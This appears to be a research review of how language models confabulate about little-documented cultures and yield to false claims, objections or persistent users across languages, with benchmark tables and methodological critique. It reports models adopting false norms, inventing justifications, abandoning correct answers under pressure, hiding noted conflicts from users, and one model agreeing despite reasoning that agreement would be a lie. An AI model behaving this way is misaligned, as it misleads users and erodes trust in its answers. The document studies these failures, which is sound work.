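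| Ordinary-sounding names | 3.2% | 37.5% |

Odd names for invented festivals are fairly safe even in the oral culture, because hardly any match a real festival. Ordinary names, such as a village's name followed by "harvest festival", would ruin the test there, because more than a third of the "invented" festivals would be real and the grader would reward models for denying that they exist.

Jung and Gonen found that models invented somewhat more about names that looked more plausible, though the correlations were only about 0.2. Testers therefore need realistic names, but the more realistic a name is, the harder it is to be sure that it refers to nothing real, especially in oral traditions. If testers use odder names for one culture than for another, the comparison will be unfair.

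A single case can be uncertain, as the Octave of Florian shows. An octave is an eight-day church celebration, and Saint Florian has churches named after him in Austria and Poland, so it would be hard to rule out that some parish has celebrated an octave for him.

Jung and Gonen rechecked 2,260 of their names with Google Search, which flagged 4.6% as existing. Excluding these barely changed the results. This is reassuring for English-language terms and events, but search engines and web corpora both depend on written records, so they miss the same oral traditions. Even things that people do write about can leave little evidence. Of the candidates that Jung and Gonen discarded, 3,402 had exactly one match in the whole corpus and would have passed as invented without it.

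The databases that supply real names have gaps too. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) first looked for Haitian foods, festivals and musicians in Wikidata, but found its coverage sparse and uneven. The paper then used Haitian community websites to confirm what it had collected and to find more.

Members of a culture could check invented names directly. For the Persian test, two native speakers with expertise in figurative language confirmed that none of the fake idioms appeared in dictionaries or ordinary usage, and a third settled disagreements. They also judged the idioms that models produced when given only a meaning. GPT-4.1 invented an expression or gave a literal phrase for 20.5% of the human-written meanings, and Qwen3-235B did so for 69.5%. The prompt asked only for the expression, so it did not allow "I don't know" as an answer.

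Automatic judges were poor substitutes for these speakers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, agreed with the human labels on only 58% to 79% of answers, depending on the task and the model under test. GPT-4.1 often mistook invented idioms for real ones.

Two speakers may be enough to check an invented saying if most of the country would know a real one, but not to check a rite said to belong to one valley. Checkers for that rite would have to come from the valley itself. To measure how often checkers recognise real customs, testers could mix in local ones that have no trace online. If each checker independently recognises 60% of these, the chance that all five on a panel miss a given custom is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if all five come from the next valley, they may miss it for the same reason, and adding more checkers from there would not help.

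Even with such a panel, grading should separate abstaining from denying that something exists, since a denial may be false. Jung and Gonen's main rate counts both as abstentions. This does little harm for invented terms like "entermolecule chemistry", but it could reward models for falsely denying that real customs exist.

### What web search can and cannot solve

Most of these experiments tested models without web search, which commercial chatbots now often use. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps chatbots abstain when asked about invented names, probably because it finds no matches. Search may therefore remove much of the problem for purely invented festivals.

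Web search helps less with real subjects that have only a few scattered sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and required them to cite sources. Web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. In many of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source that did not support the claim. *HalluHard*'s subjects are not cultural, but obscure sources are similarly hard to find and read. If the only online source about a festival is a short notice, a model could likewise cite it correctly and make up the rest.

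Search can also make over-refusal worse. Jung and Gonen expect search to work less well outside English, because models will find too few pages about things that exist. They add that some organisations cannot let a model search the web because of privacy, security or cost.

For an unrecorded oral tradition, searching more thoroughly cannot distinguish a real rite from an invented one, because searches for either return nothing. A model can say that it found no record instead of inventing a date. But if it concludes from the empty results that a real rite does not exist, a user who grew up with that rite still gets a wrong answer.

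## Experiments with false claims about a named country

When a user makes a false claim about how people behave in a real country, rather than about an invented festival, the model may have learned the correct information. Researchers can then test whether its answers stay consistent with that information. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three open models in *The Culture Within*. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries.

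### One scenario in several versions

The scenarios are based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to social customs hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted norms from the guide, meaning statements about how people usually behave. For each norm, the model wrote a short situation, a question, and a contradictory norm that supports the opposite answer.

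In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, Indonesians do not open gifts as soon as they receive them. There are eight versions of the prompt, and these four matter most here:

- **No country:** the situation and the question only.
- **Country:** the prompt adds "This interaction takes place in Indonesia."
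- **Country and true norm:** it also adds "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving."
- **Country and contradictory norm:** it adds "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" instead.

The last version applies pressure through a stated false claim. The models answered in their own words and, in a separate run, chose between two options. Two other language models judged whether each free-text answer matched the documented norm, without seeing which version had produced it. They agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed they were usually stricter. These are the shares of all free-text answers that matched, which Arif and colleagues call aligned:

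| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

One false sentence lowered the aligned share by 32 to 47 percentage points, and all three models did worse than they would have without knowing the country. They picked the right one of two options 29% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

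An answer can be unaligned without being a confabulation. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths and museums. The answer left out family, the subject of the documented norm, but contained nothing false. Most answers to the contradictory norm were worse. A separate check found that Llama followed the false norm in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 82% and Qwen in 56%. Fewer than one answer in ten followed it while expressing doubt. Given only the country, Llama answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but given the false norm, it answered that declining is impolite.

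When Llama chose the false option in the two-option test, it also invented a cultural justification in 8 of 12 sampled cases. In one, it said that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean. The prompt contained nothing like this, so here a user's false claim led the model to invent another.

A model that follows a false norm may be accepting it only as a rule for the scenario. "Gifts are opened immediately", for example, can be read as a rule for one particular party, which an assistant could reasonably accept. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt. In an Egyptian scenario, it wrote that the eldest member of a household traditionally has authority but that the prompt had overridden this. That reading fits Llama's answers much less well, because Llama stated the norm as the country's own custom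 in 12 of 15 such answers and never attributed it to the prompt.

### How the user presents the claim

Arif and colleagues then kept the wording of the false norm fixed and changed only what surrounded it. They used 400 scenarios for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen. The table gives the share of aligned answers:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
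| Stated plainly after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Stated plainly before the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen looks much more robust than the other models when a false claim has no source, but it does no better than they do when the claim has one. A model that searches the web constantly reads claims with sources, so false claims with sources are the most likely to cause trouble in practice.

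Some of this deference is reasonable, since a guidebook is better evidence than hearsay. The effect of word order is harder to defend, because putting the false norm before the country instead of after it raised the aligned share by 21 to 33 points without adding any evidence.

Qwen's 91% is also higher than its roughly 75% when no norm is stated. The false claim may have helped by showing Qwen which behaviour the question was about, so that it corrected the claim instead of giving general advice.

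Two of the models yielded more to false claims when the country was named, even though the name identifies the customs to check the claim against. Across all the scenarios, naming the country lowered the aligned share under a false norm from 28.4% to 17.9% for Llama and from 25.7% to 17.1% for Gemma. Qwen's share barely changed (44.6% and 44.0%). These figures use one judge's labels, so they differ slightly from those in the first table.

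Naming the country had a similar effect on true norms. When a true norm from outside the English-speaking countries differed from what a model would say by default, the models followed it in 61–67% of cases if the prompt didn't name the country and in 88–92% if it did. Gemma said it was false that people point with their chin, but accepted the claim once the prompt mentioned Samoa. Naming a country seems to make models more likely to believe a claim about customs, whether or not it is true, although Arif and colleagues caution that the two prompts also differ in length and wording.

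This complicates efforts to make models more sceptical. When a user describes a real custom without saying where it comes from, models already respond with disbelief in about a third of these cases.

### Whether the model still has the right answer

A wrong answer under a false norm could mean that the model never knew the custom, or that it knew and gave way. To separate the two, Arif and colleagues intervened inside Llama and Gemma. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier words. The test had four steps:

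1. Ask each question with the country only. Scenarios that the model answers correctly count as known, and the rest as unknown.
2. Add the false norm and see how many answers are still right.
3. Leave the false norm in the prompt, but block attention to its words while the model writes its answer.
4. Compare how many right answers return among the known and unknown scenarios.

| Aligned answers | Llama, known | Llama, unknown | Gemma, known | Gemma, unknown |
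|---|---|---|---|---|
| False norm readable | 25.5% | 7.3% | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 13.9% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

Most of the known answers came back, but few of the unknown ones did. The false norm had therefore overridden the model's knowledge without removing it. Qwen's design does not allow the same blocking, so the researchers overwrote its internal record of the false norm. Aligned answers rose from 53.3% to 93.4% on known scenarios and fell slightly on unknown ones.

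In the bottom row, blocking the false norm in every layer gave almost the same overall results as never including it in the prompt (58.0% and 58.8% for Llama, 66.5% and 68.0% for Gemma). This is expected, because a prompt cannot change what training has stored, and blocking a sentence in every layer is close to deleting it. The match is mainly useful as a sign that the intervention had no other effect. Blocking an equally long piece of the situation instead did not restore the correct answers.

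The middle row is more informative. The researchers blocked only 4 of Llama's 32 layers and 6 of Gemma's 48, so the model could still read the false norm in all the others, yet most known answers came back. True and false norms take effect at about the same depth, and the researchers found no sign that Llama or Gemma effectively checks the claim in a separate step. They also measured an internal signal of conflict between the norm and the country. Ranking answers by this signal separated those that followed the false norm from those that didn't only slightly better than chance in Llama and Gemma (57.5, where 50 is chance) and rather better in Qwen (73.1).

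Teaching a model more about a country would therefore not be enough to make it resist false claims about that country. When Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on country knowledge alone, the models yielded even more.

### Level of error and fall under pressure

Models did resist somewhat better for countries they knew better. Across the 75 countries, the aligned share under a false norm correlated with the aligned share for the country alone at 0.31 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.56 for Qwen. Llama's figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.54. The same pattern holds for individual scenarios in the full benchmark:

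| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scenarios | 5,362 | 5,934 | 6,965 |
| Unknown scenarios | 3,899 | 3,327 | 2,296 |
| Known: aligned under a false norm | 26.1% | 23.5% | 52.2% |
| Unknown: aligned under a false norm | 6.5% | 5.8% | 19.2% |

The unknown scenarios are, by definition, the ones that the model failed to answer correctly before anyone made a false claim, so pressure could reduce correct answers only on the known scenarios. There, Llama's aligned share fell from 100% to 26.1%. These results therefore don't show that pressure does more damage where a model knows less.

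Suppose that Llama knows 80% of the norms of one country and 40% of those of another, and resists at the rates in the table. Under a false norm, the aligned share for the first country is 0.8 × 26.1 + 0.2 × 6.5, or 22.2%. For the second it is 0.4 × 26.1 + 0.6 × 6.5, or 14.3%. The shares of answers that are not aligned are then:

| | Well-known country | Little-known country |
|---|---|---|
| Without a false claim | 20.0% | 60.0% |
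| With a false claim | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 57.8 | 25.7 |

The error rate is higher for the little-known country in both rows, but it rises more than twice as much for the well-known one. Errors become 3.9 times as common for the well-known country and 1.4 times as common for the little-known one. With Qwen's rates, the increases would be 34.4 points for the well-known country and 7.6 for the little-known one. Models would therefore seem more vulnerable to pressure about the little-known country if a study reported only how often they resist, and less vulnerable if it reported only the increase.

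Results for real countries suggest that known norms are easier to override for some countries than for others, which the calculation does not allow for. Arif and colleagues compared five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) with the other 70. When the prompt gave only the country, the aligned share was 6.9 to 8.7 points higher for the English-speaking countries, depending on the model. When the prompt included a false norm, it was 8.0 to 16.6 points higher. The false norm therefore lowered the aligned share by about the same amount in both groups, or by less for the English-speaking countries. If only the share of known norms had mattered, Llama's fall would have been about 6 points larger for the English-speaking countries.

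The models' default advice may explain this. When no country is named, all three models give advice that suits the United States and similar places. This advice matches the true norm in 64–74% of scenarios about the English-speaking countries, but in only 38–50% of the others. A false claim about Australia therefore usually pushes a model away from its default, while a false claim about Indonesia, such as that the host should open the present at once, often pushes the model back towards it.

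This result gives some support to the idea that pressure adds to the disadvantage of less represented cultures, an effect that would not show up if we compared only known and unknown norms. But the 70 other countries include France, Germany and Japan, so the experiment compares English-speaking countries with all others, not well-documented cultures with thinly documented ones.

The aligned share also misses some of the harm on unknown norms. When the prompt named only the country, 9% to 18% of answers were partly aligned, and most of those the researchers sampled had simply left out the behaviour in question. When the prompt added a false norm, only 7% of these partly aligned answers became fully aligned in Gemma, 8% in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Partly aligned answers became rarer overall and wrong ones more common. Some vague answers must therefore have become false, which increases confabulation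 without changing the aligned share. As a result, the example understates the increase for the little-known country.

Stronger models also seem to start with more errors about some places than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared survey results with four frontier models' estimates of how acceptable people find various behaviours. Errors were lower for more developed societies, and asking in the local survey language helped only modestly. Development roughly indicates how well documented a society is, since more tends to be written about richer countries.

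### Customs assigned to the wrong country

CultureLens reverses a country's norm, whereas *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes a real norm to the wrong country. The researchers collected 2,348 culture-specific norms from 49 countries, partly by surveying people who lived there. For each norm, GPT-5.5 wrote a plausible statement attributing it to another country in the same region. The researchers asked 21 models whether each statement was culturally accurate, and GPT-5.5 graded the replies.

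A reply counted as harmful if the model accepted the false statement, or noticed an error but then gave further wrong information. The share of harmful replies was 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52.7% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, 41.2%, but it often refused on the grounds that it was meant for software work. o3-mini had the next lowest, 44.1%.

These models are larger and more varied than the three in CultureLens, and they were under little pressure because the prompt was a direct question about whether the statement was accurate. They did much better on statements that presented a local norm as a rule for all people, giving harmful replies in 1.8% to 17.1% of cases. Models may identify a custom as local more reliably than they identify where it belongs. Alternatively, a claim about what everyone must do may be easy to reject without any knowledge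 of the custom.

The rates for wrong countries are probably too high, because neighbouring countries share customs. For example, Liang and colleagues list a Chinese norm against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls a funeral rite. People in Japan avoid it for a similar reason. A statement that moved the norm to Japan would be true, but a model that accepted it would still be graded harmful, because the researchers told the grader that the statement contained an error. Annotators confirmed that each norm was specific to a culture, but the researchers describe no check that the second country lacked it. Regrading a sample with two other models changed no model's overall harmful rate by more than 5.8 points, but those graders received the same instructions.

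In another part of the study, the researchers asked about one country at a time whether a norm was "specifically tied" to it. GPT-5.4 said yes for the wrong country in the same region 7.6% of the time, but it also said no for the right country 55.2% of the time. The question asked whether a norm belonged to one country and not to most others, which made "no" the safer answer for every country. Comparing the 7.6% with the 52.7% above therefore cannot isolate the effect of stating the false claim as fact instead of asking a neutral question.

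Liang and colleagues include 388 norms from Indonesia and 26 from Ethiopia. They do not break down the harmful replies by country, so their results do not show whether models were easier to mislead about one country than the other.

### False claims and stronger models

Arif and colleagues' three models have 8 to 27 billion parameters, and larger models might resist false claims better. Tests on general facts suggest that size alone does not solve the problem. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For all three, the rate was almost the same whether the subject was well known or obscure.

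When the false sentence came after a model had given its own answer, Claude accepted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study accepted it less often on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more readers. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it on 84.6% of questions about the least-read subjects and 53.8% of those about the most-read. The model had probably not learned some of the obscure facts, but the result still suggests that limited knowledge may matter more when a user disputes an answer than when the false claim comes first.

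Instructions also strongly affect how often models follow a false claim. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. As with Qwen's Egyptian answer, much of this behavior may come from treating the prompt as material to work from. A user who makes an honest mistake about a custom is unlikely to tell the model to use its own knowledge.

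In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) made sure that the models could answer correctly without help. They selected questions on health, psychology and economics that every model in the study had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then supplied a document arguing for a wrong answer. They also used two existing sets of questions. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, adopted the wrong answer in most cases on every set except one, whose false claims were easy to spot. Only about a third of replies mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Gemini and the two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer a user would see.

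These results on general facts show that stronger models can also abandon what they have learned, but they do not compare cultures, so they do not show that this happens more for underrepresented places. The two studies of customs use only English prompts and treat a country as a culture, which hides differences between regions, generations and communities. Every norm in CultureLens comes from a published English-language guide, which is unlikely to include a custom that only one valley follows. Even the countries that these models have learned least about are therefore far better documented than the cultures for which confabulation is likely to be worst.

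Questions about conduct also differ from requests for examples. When a user makes a false claim about whether a host opens a present right away or later, the claim already contains the wrong answer, so a model that agrees only has to repeat it, perhaps with an invented reason. A user who insists that a valley has three harvest songs supplies no titles, so the model must either make them up or decline.

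## Experiments with users who dispute the answer, in several languages

The false claims about customs in the previous experiments were all in English. Developers also do most preference training in English, so what a chatbot learns about when to agree with users and when to correct them may carry over badly to other languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models in 38 languages.

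### Agreement with opinions in 38 languages

The test consists of leading questions on 33 topics, from diet to tax evasion. In one, a user who now eats only meat asks whether the model agrees that plants are mostly toxic. Each question comes with two ready-made replies. For the diet question, one reply calls the diet an excellent choice, and the other cites the scientific consensus for a balanced diet. The researchers machine-translated the questions and replies from English, and two fluent volunteers per language checked the translations.

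The models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters, wrote nothing themselves. The researchers calculated how probable each model found each reply, using the average log-probability of its N tokens:

score = (log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)) / N

Without the division by N, the longer reply would usually lose just for being longer. For example, a 20-token reply whose log-probabilities add up to −40 scores −2.0. A 30-token reply with a total of −57 scores −1.9, so the model counts as preferring it. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions for which the agreeing reply scores higher:

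| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from training | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
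| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

The last five languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in these than in the high-resource languages.

This may be because the models barely understand the Khmer text, rather than because they defer more to users in Khmer. A model that could not tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, if nothing else favoured either reply. The rates for the last five languages are between 35% and 57%, so the models may be losing their usual preference for the disagreeing reply because of poor understanding. The gap is also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen), as one would expect from a general failure to understand.

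On dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, well above chance. Even this may be an effect of repeated wording. In the examples that Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's words, and a model may predict repeated words easily even in a language it handles poorly.

Shah and colleagues attribute the effect largely to token splitting. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rates were higher in languages whose words split into more tokens. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which split Indian scripts into fewer tokens, had almost no gap in sycophancy between the high-resource languages and the low-resource ones, which include nine languages of India. The researchers call this causal evidence, but the developers of these two models also trained them more on those languages,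 so the comparison can't separate the effect of token splitting from the effect of training.

Their regression does not settle the matter either. The three language groups alone explain 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model, and adding language family and script raises this to between 61% and 91%. However, 13 of the 38 languages each use a script that no other language in the sample uses, so a regression with a separate term for each script can fit those languages almost perfectly whatever the real cause is.

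The study shows that models' preference for replies that disagree with the user weakens in languages with little training text. It can't show whether models invent more, because the models wrote no replies. It also doesn't test knowledge of local cultures, since the questions are the same in every language, only translated.

### Free replies in other languages

When models write their own replies, language still affects how often they agree with an opinion, but the differences don't follow the amount of training text. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked three older commercial models about 353 opinions in six languages, all of which have plenty of text. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% of the opinions in French but only 2% in Portuguese. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% in Arabic, 18% in English and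 10% in Portuguese. The prompts attribute each opinion to a friend of the user, so these figures measure agreement with the opinion more than deference to the user.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested models with false statements instead of opinions. Four of its seven models were less likely in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English to tell users outright that a statement was false. There is far more text online in Chinese than in Yoruba, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier findings conflict. Two of the studies it cites found more sycophancy outside English, while another found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

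### Whether the model was right to begin with

None of these studies separates a model that knows the answer and gives way from one that never knew it. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, do so by asking each question twice. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without pressure. The user then objects without suggesting another answer, for example "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." There are four possible outcomes:

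| | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong at first | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

"Honest uncertainty" is a generous name, since a model that sticks to a wrong answer has not expressed any uncertainty.

Pokharel and Agrawal tested three models in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, they used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, and 100 from Global MMLU, which covers academic subjects. The table shows the TruthfulQA results for all six languages combined. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

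| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 24.5% | 40.8% | 60.5% |
| True sycophancy | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.5% |
| Honest uncertainty | 11.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Uninformed deference | 41.2% | 26.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of right answers that changed | 49% | 36% | 21% |
| Share of wrong answers that changed | 79% | 74% | 64% |

Llama, for example, was right at first in 47.8% of cases and changed its answer in 49% of those (23.4% of all cases). It was wrong at first in the other 52.2% and changed its answer in 79% of those (41.2% of all cases). All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, and the same is true on Global MMLU. This supports the idea that models are more easily persuaded to change their answers when they lack knowledge.

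But changing a wrong answer does not add an error, and it can remove one. Between 40% and 45% of the changes in the uninformed deference group ended on the right answer. Random switching would produce a similar share if the questions have three or four options, as the printed examples do. If we assume that 42.5% of these changes were corrections for every model, pressure raised the error rate on TruthfulQA by about 6 points for Llama, 11 for Qwen and 10 for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama changed its answers most often, but its error rate rose the least because it started with the most wrong answers, and its corrections offset about three quarters of the right answers it lost.

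When a user disputes a model's answer on a multiple-choice test, the model may switch to the correct option by chance. But if it first said "I don't know any" and then makes up a song title under pressure, that title will almost never be correct.

The study also has no condition in which the user asks again without objecting. Some of the changes may therefore have come from answering twice rather than from the objection.

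### Why Qwen gave way most in English

Qwen 2.5 had its highest accuracy in English and also gave way most there. In Japanese it did the reverse:

| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, TruthfulQA | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that changed, TruthfulQA | 64% | 10% |
| Right at first, Global MMLU | 73% | 52% |
| Right answers that changed, Global MMLU | 63% | 25% |

On TruthfulQA, an objection made Qwen abandon about 45 right answers per 100 questions in English but only 6 in Japanese. Llama gave way most in Russian. GPT-5.4 mini gave way most in English on TruthfulQA and in Japanese on Global MMLU.

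This finding and that of the 38-language study could both be true, although they seem to conflict. All six of Pokharel and Agrawal's languages belong to the high-resource group in the larger study, so a model could give way to users more in English than in Japanese and still give way most in Khmer. The choice of models does not explain the apparent conflict, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

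The tasks also differ. In the larger study, the user states an opinion at the start and the researchers compare two fixed replies. In the smaller one, the user disputes a factual answer the model has already chosen. A model has to understand an objection to change its answer in response, so weaker Japanese might even make Qwen less likely to do so, but nobody has tested this.

Across the six languages, every language model tended to give way more in the languages where it was more accurate, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.83 on the two tests. But when Pokharel and Agrawal checked this with a mixed-effects model, the association was clear in only one of the six combinations of language model and test. Qwen's results are therefore not enough to conclude that models in general give way more in languages they know better.

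### Which forms of pressure work best

A plain assertion can move a model more than an appeal to authority. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on questions about images, such as clock faces and tissue samples. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a user propose a specific wrong answer in five ways. These are the shares of answers that changed to the user's, averaged over the models:

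| How the user puts the wrong answer | With the question | After the model has answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 58% | 52% |
| Claim to authority | 45% | 35% |
| Other people agree | 40% | 41% |
| "I believe" | 30% | 33% |
| Strong personal conviction | 24% | 24% |

When the prompts were reworded, the plain statement and the claim to authority still ranked first and second, but the results did not clearly separate strong conviction from the two forms above it. This test covered only pressure that came with the question. A user who says how sure they are may reveal that the claim is only an opinion, while a plain statement reads as a fact.

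The most effective form of pressure also depends on the model. In Pokharel and Agrawal's study, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% to 48% of its right answers when the user flatly called them incorrect, but no more than 18% under any other form. Llama gave way most when the user said that reconsidering would mean a lot to them. A study that uses only one form could therefore rank the same models differently from a study that uses another.

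### Prompts that help models keep a right answer

Pokharel and Agrawal tried four additions to the prompt. The table gives the change in the share of right answers that a model abandoned, in percentage points, first for TruthfulQA and then for Global MMLU:

| Addition to the prompt | Llama | Qwen | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not change your answer just because someone disagrees | +3.5, −4.0 | −13.1, −26.0 | −16.4, −14.2 |
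| Other people think the answer may be wrong | +1.8, +13.5 | −19.1, −11.3 | −5.3, +0.1 |
| Reason step by step | −22.0, −28.0 | −24.9, −32.9 | −14.7, −13.2 |
| Reason briefly in English, then answer | −22.6, −22.9 | −26.7, −34.1 | −18.2, −16.4 |

For Llama and Qwen, asking for reasoning worked better than telling the model to stand firm. For GPT-5.4 mini, telling it to stand firm worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning, but not as well as reasoning in English. The prompt in the second row was meant to create distance by bringing in a third party. Its poor results are unsurprising, because its wording, "Others have indicated that this answer may be incorrect", also puts pressure on the model.

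Reasoning in English may help partly by improving the model's knowledge. For GPT-5.4 mini, it raised accuracy before any pressure from 79.5% to 87.8% on Global MMLU, though not on TruthfulQA. Choosing a separate remedy for each of the four outcomes reduced the rates by at most another 0.4 points, so knowing why a model had given way was of little practical benefit.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested an even simpler method, making each reply begin with "Wait a minute" or a translation of it. Models then challenged false statements more often, but also challenged some true ones.

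These prompts help a model use knowledge it already has. If no training text mentions a village song, the model has nothing to retrieve about it in any language. Reasoning could even make things worse, since reasoning models had some of the highest rates when Jung and Gonen asked about invented things.

### Insistence after a denial

In the opening example, the model says it knows no harvest songs from the valley, and the user insists that they exist. Unlike in an ordinary factual dispute, the model has no right answer to maintain. The user also supplies no wrong answer for it to repeat, unlike in Arif and colleagues' tests with contradictory norms.

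The nearest large test is SPINE, in which a simulated user keeps defending a false belief for up to 25 turns. The table leaves out the questions on which a model did not state the correct position in its first reply:

| Model | Questions on which it first stated the correct position | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 91 (97%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 84 (91%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 71 (73%) |
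| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 63 (64%) |

Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own result may be biased. In one conversation with a user who believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek gave way at the twelfth turn, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Tang and colleagues found that models gave way much less when the user followed a prewritten script. The five-turn dialogues in an earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), may therefore underestimate the effect of a persistent user.

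SPINE shows that persistence can overturn a correction even when the model knows the facts, but here too the user supplies the false claim.

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the songs. It tested a leading commercial-grade model on 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam that each require an image, with the image replaced by a blank. The instructions allowed the model to abstain, and it did so on 6 questions in one run and 4 in another. In the first run, the user then claimed that three specialists agreed on a particular answer. In the second, the user only asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider. The model abandoned all ten abstentions. In one case, it correctly declined, then described the blank image in two incompatible ways.

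Ten cases are very few, and some may repeat the same question across the two runs. Even if all ten were independent, a true rate of 75% would produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Abstentions were also unstable without pressure, since three questions got an abstention in one run and an answer in the other before the user had objected. Not every later answer is an invention, because the text of a question often contains enough information to answer it without the image.

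Insistence can also make models abstain from answering more often. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved evidence. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised the abstention rate by 41.3 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. It made almost no difference for Gemma, and Nemotron hardly ever abstained. The user in this test asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that finds no confirmation can easily say so. The result may not carry over to other kinds of requests, such as asking for three song titles.

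Pressing a model to answer can also bring out real knowledge. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as an extra option. The models chose it for about a third of the questions. When the researchers removed that option and asked those questions again, about 66% of the answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 32% of the answers and guessed half of the remaining 68% correctly.

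The balance would be much worse for song titles, because a random guess at a title is almost never right. If the same 32% applied to them, which is only an assumption, 100 overturned abstentions would give the user 32 real titles and about 68 invented ones.

### Well-documented and underrepresented cultures

No published experiment seems to compare well-documented and underrepresented cultures on how models respond when a user insists after a denial. Existing studies show that models that abstain more often when asked about invented things also tend to abstain more often about rare real ones, and that persistent users can get models to abandon correct positions even on familiar subjects. Insistence therefore probably leads models to invent details about little-documented traditions, but it is unknown whether a denial is easier to overturn when it concerns such a tradition.

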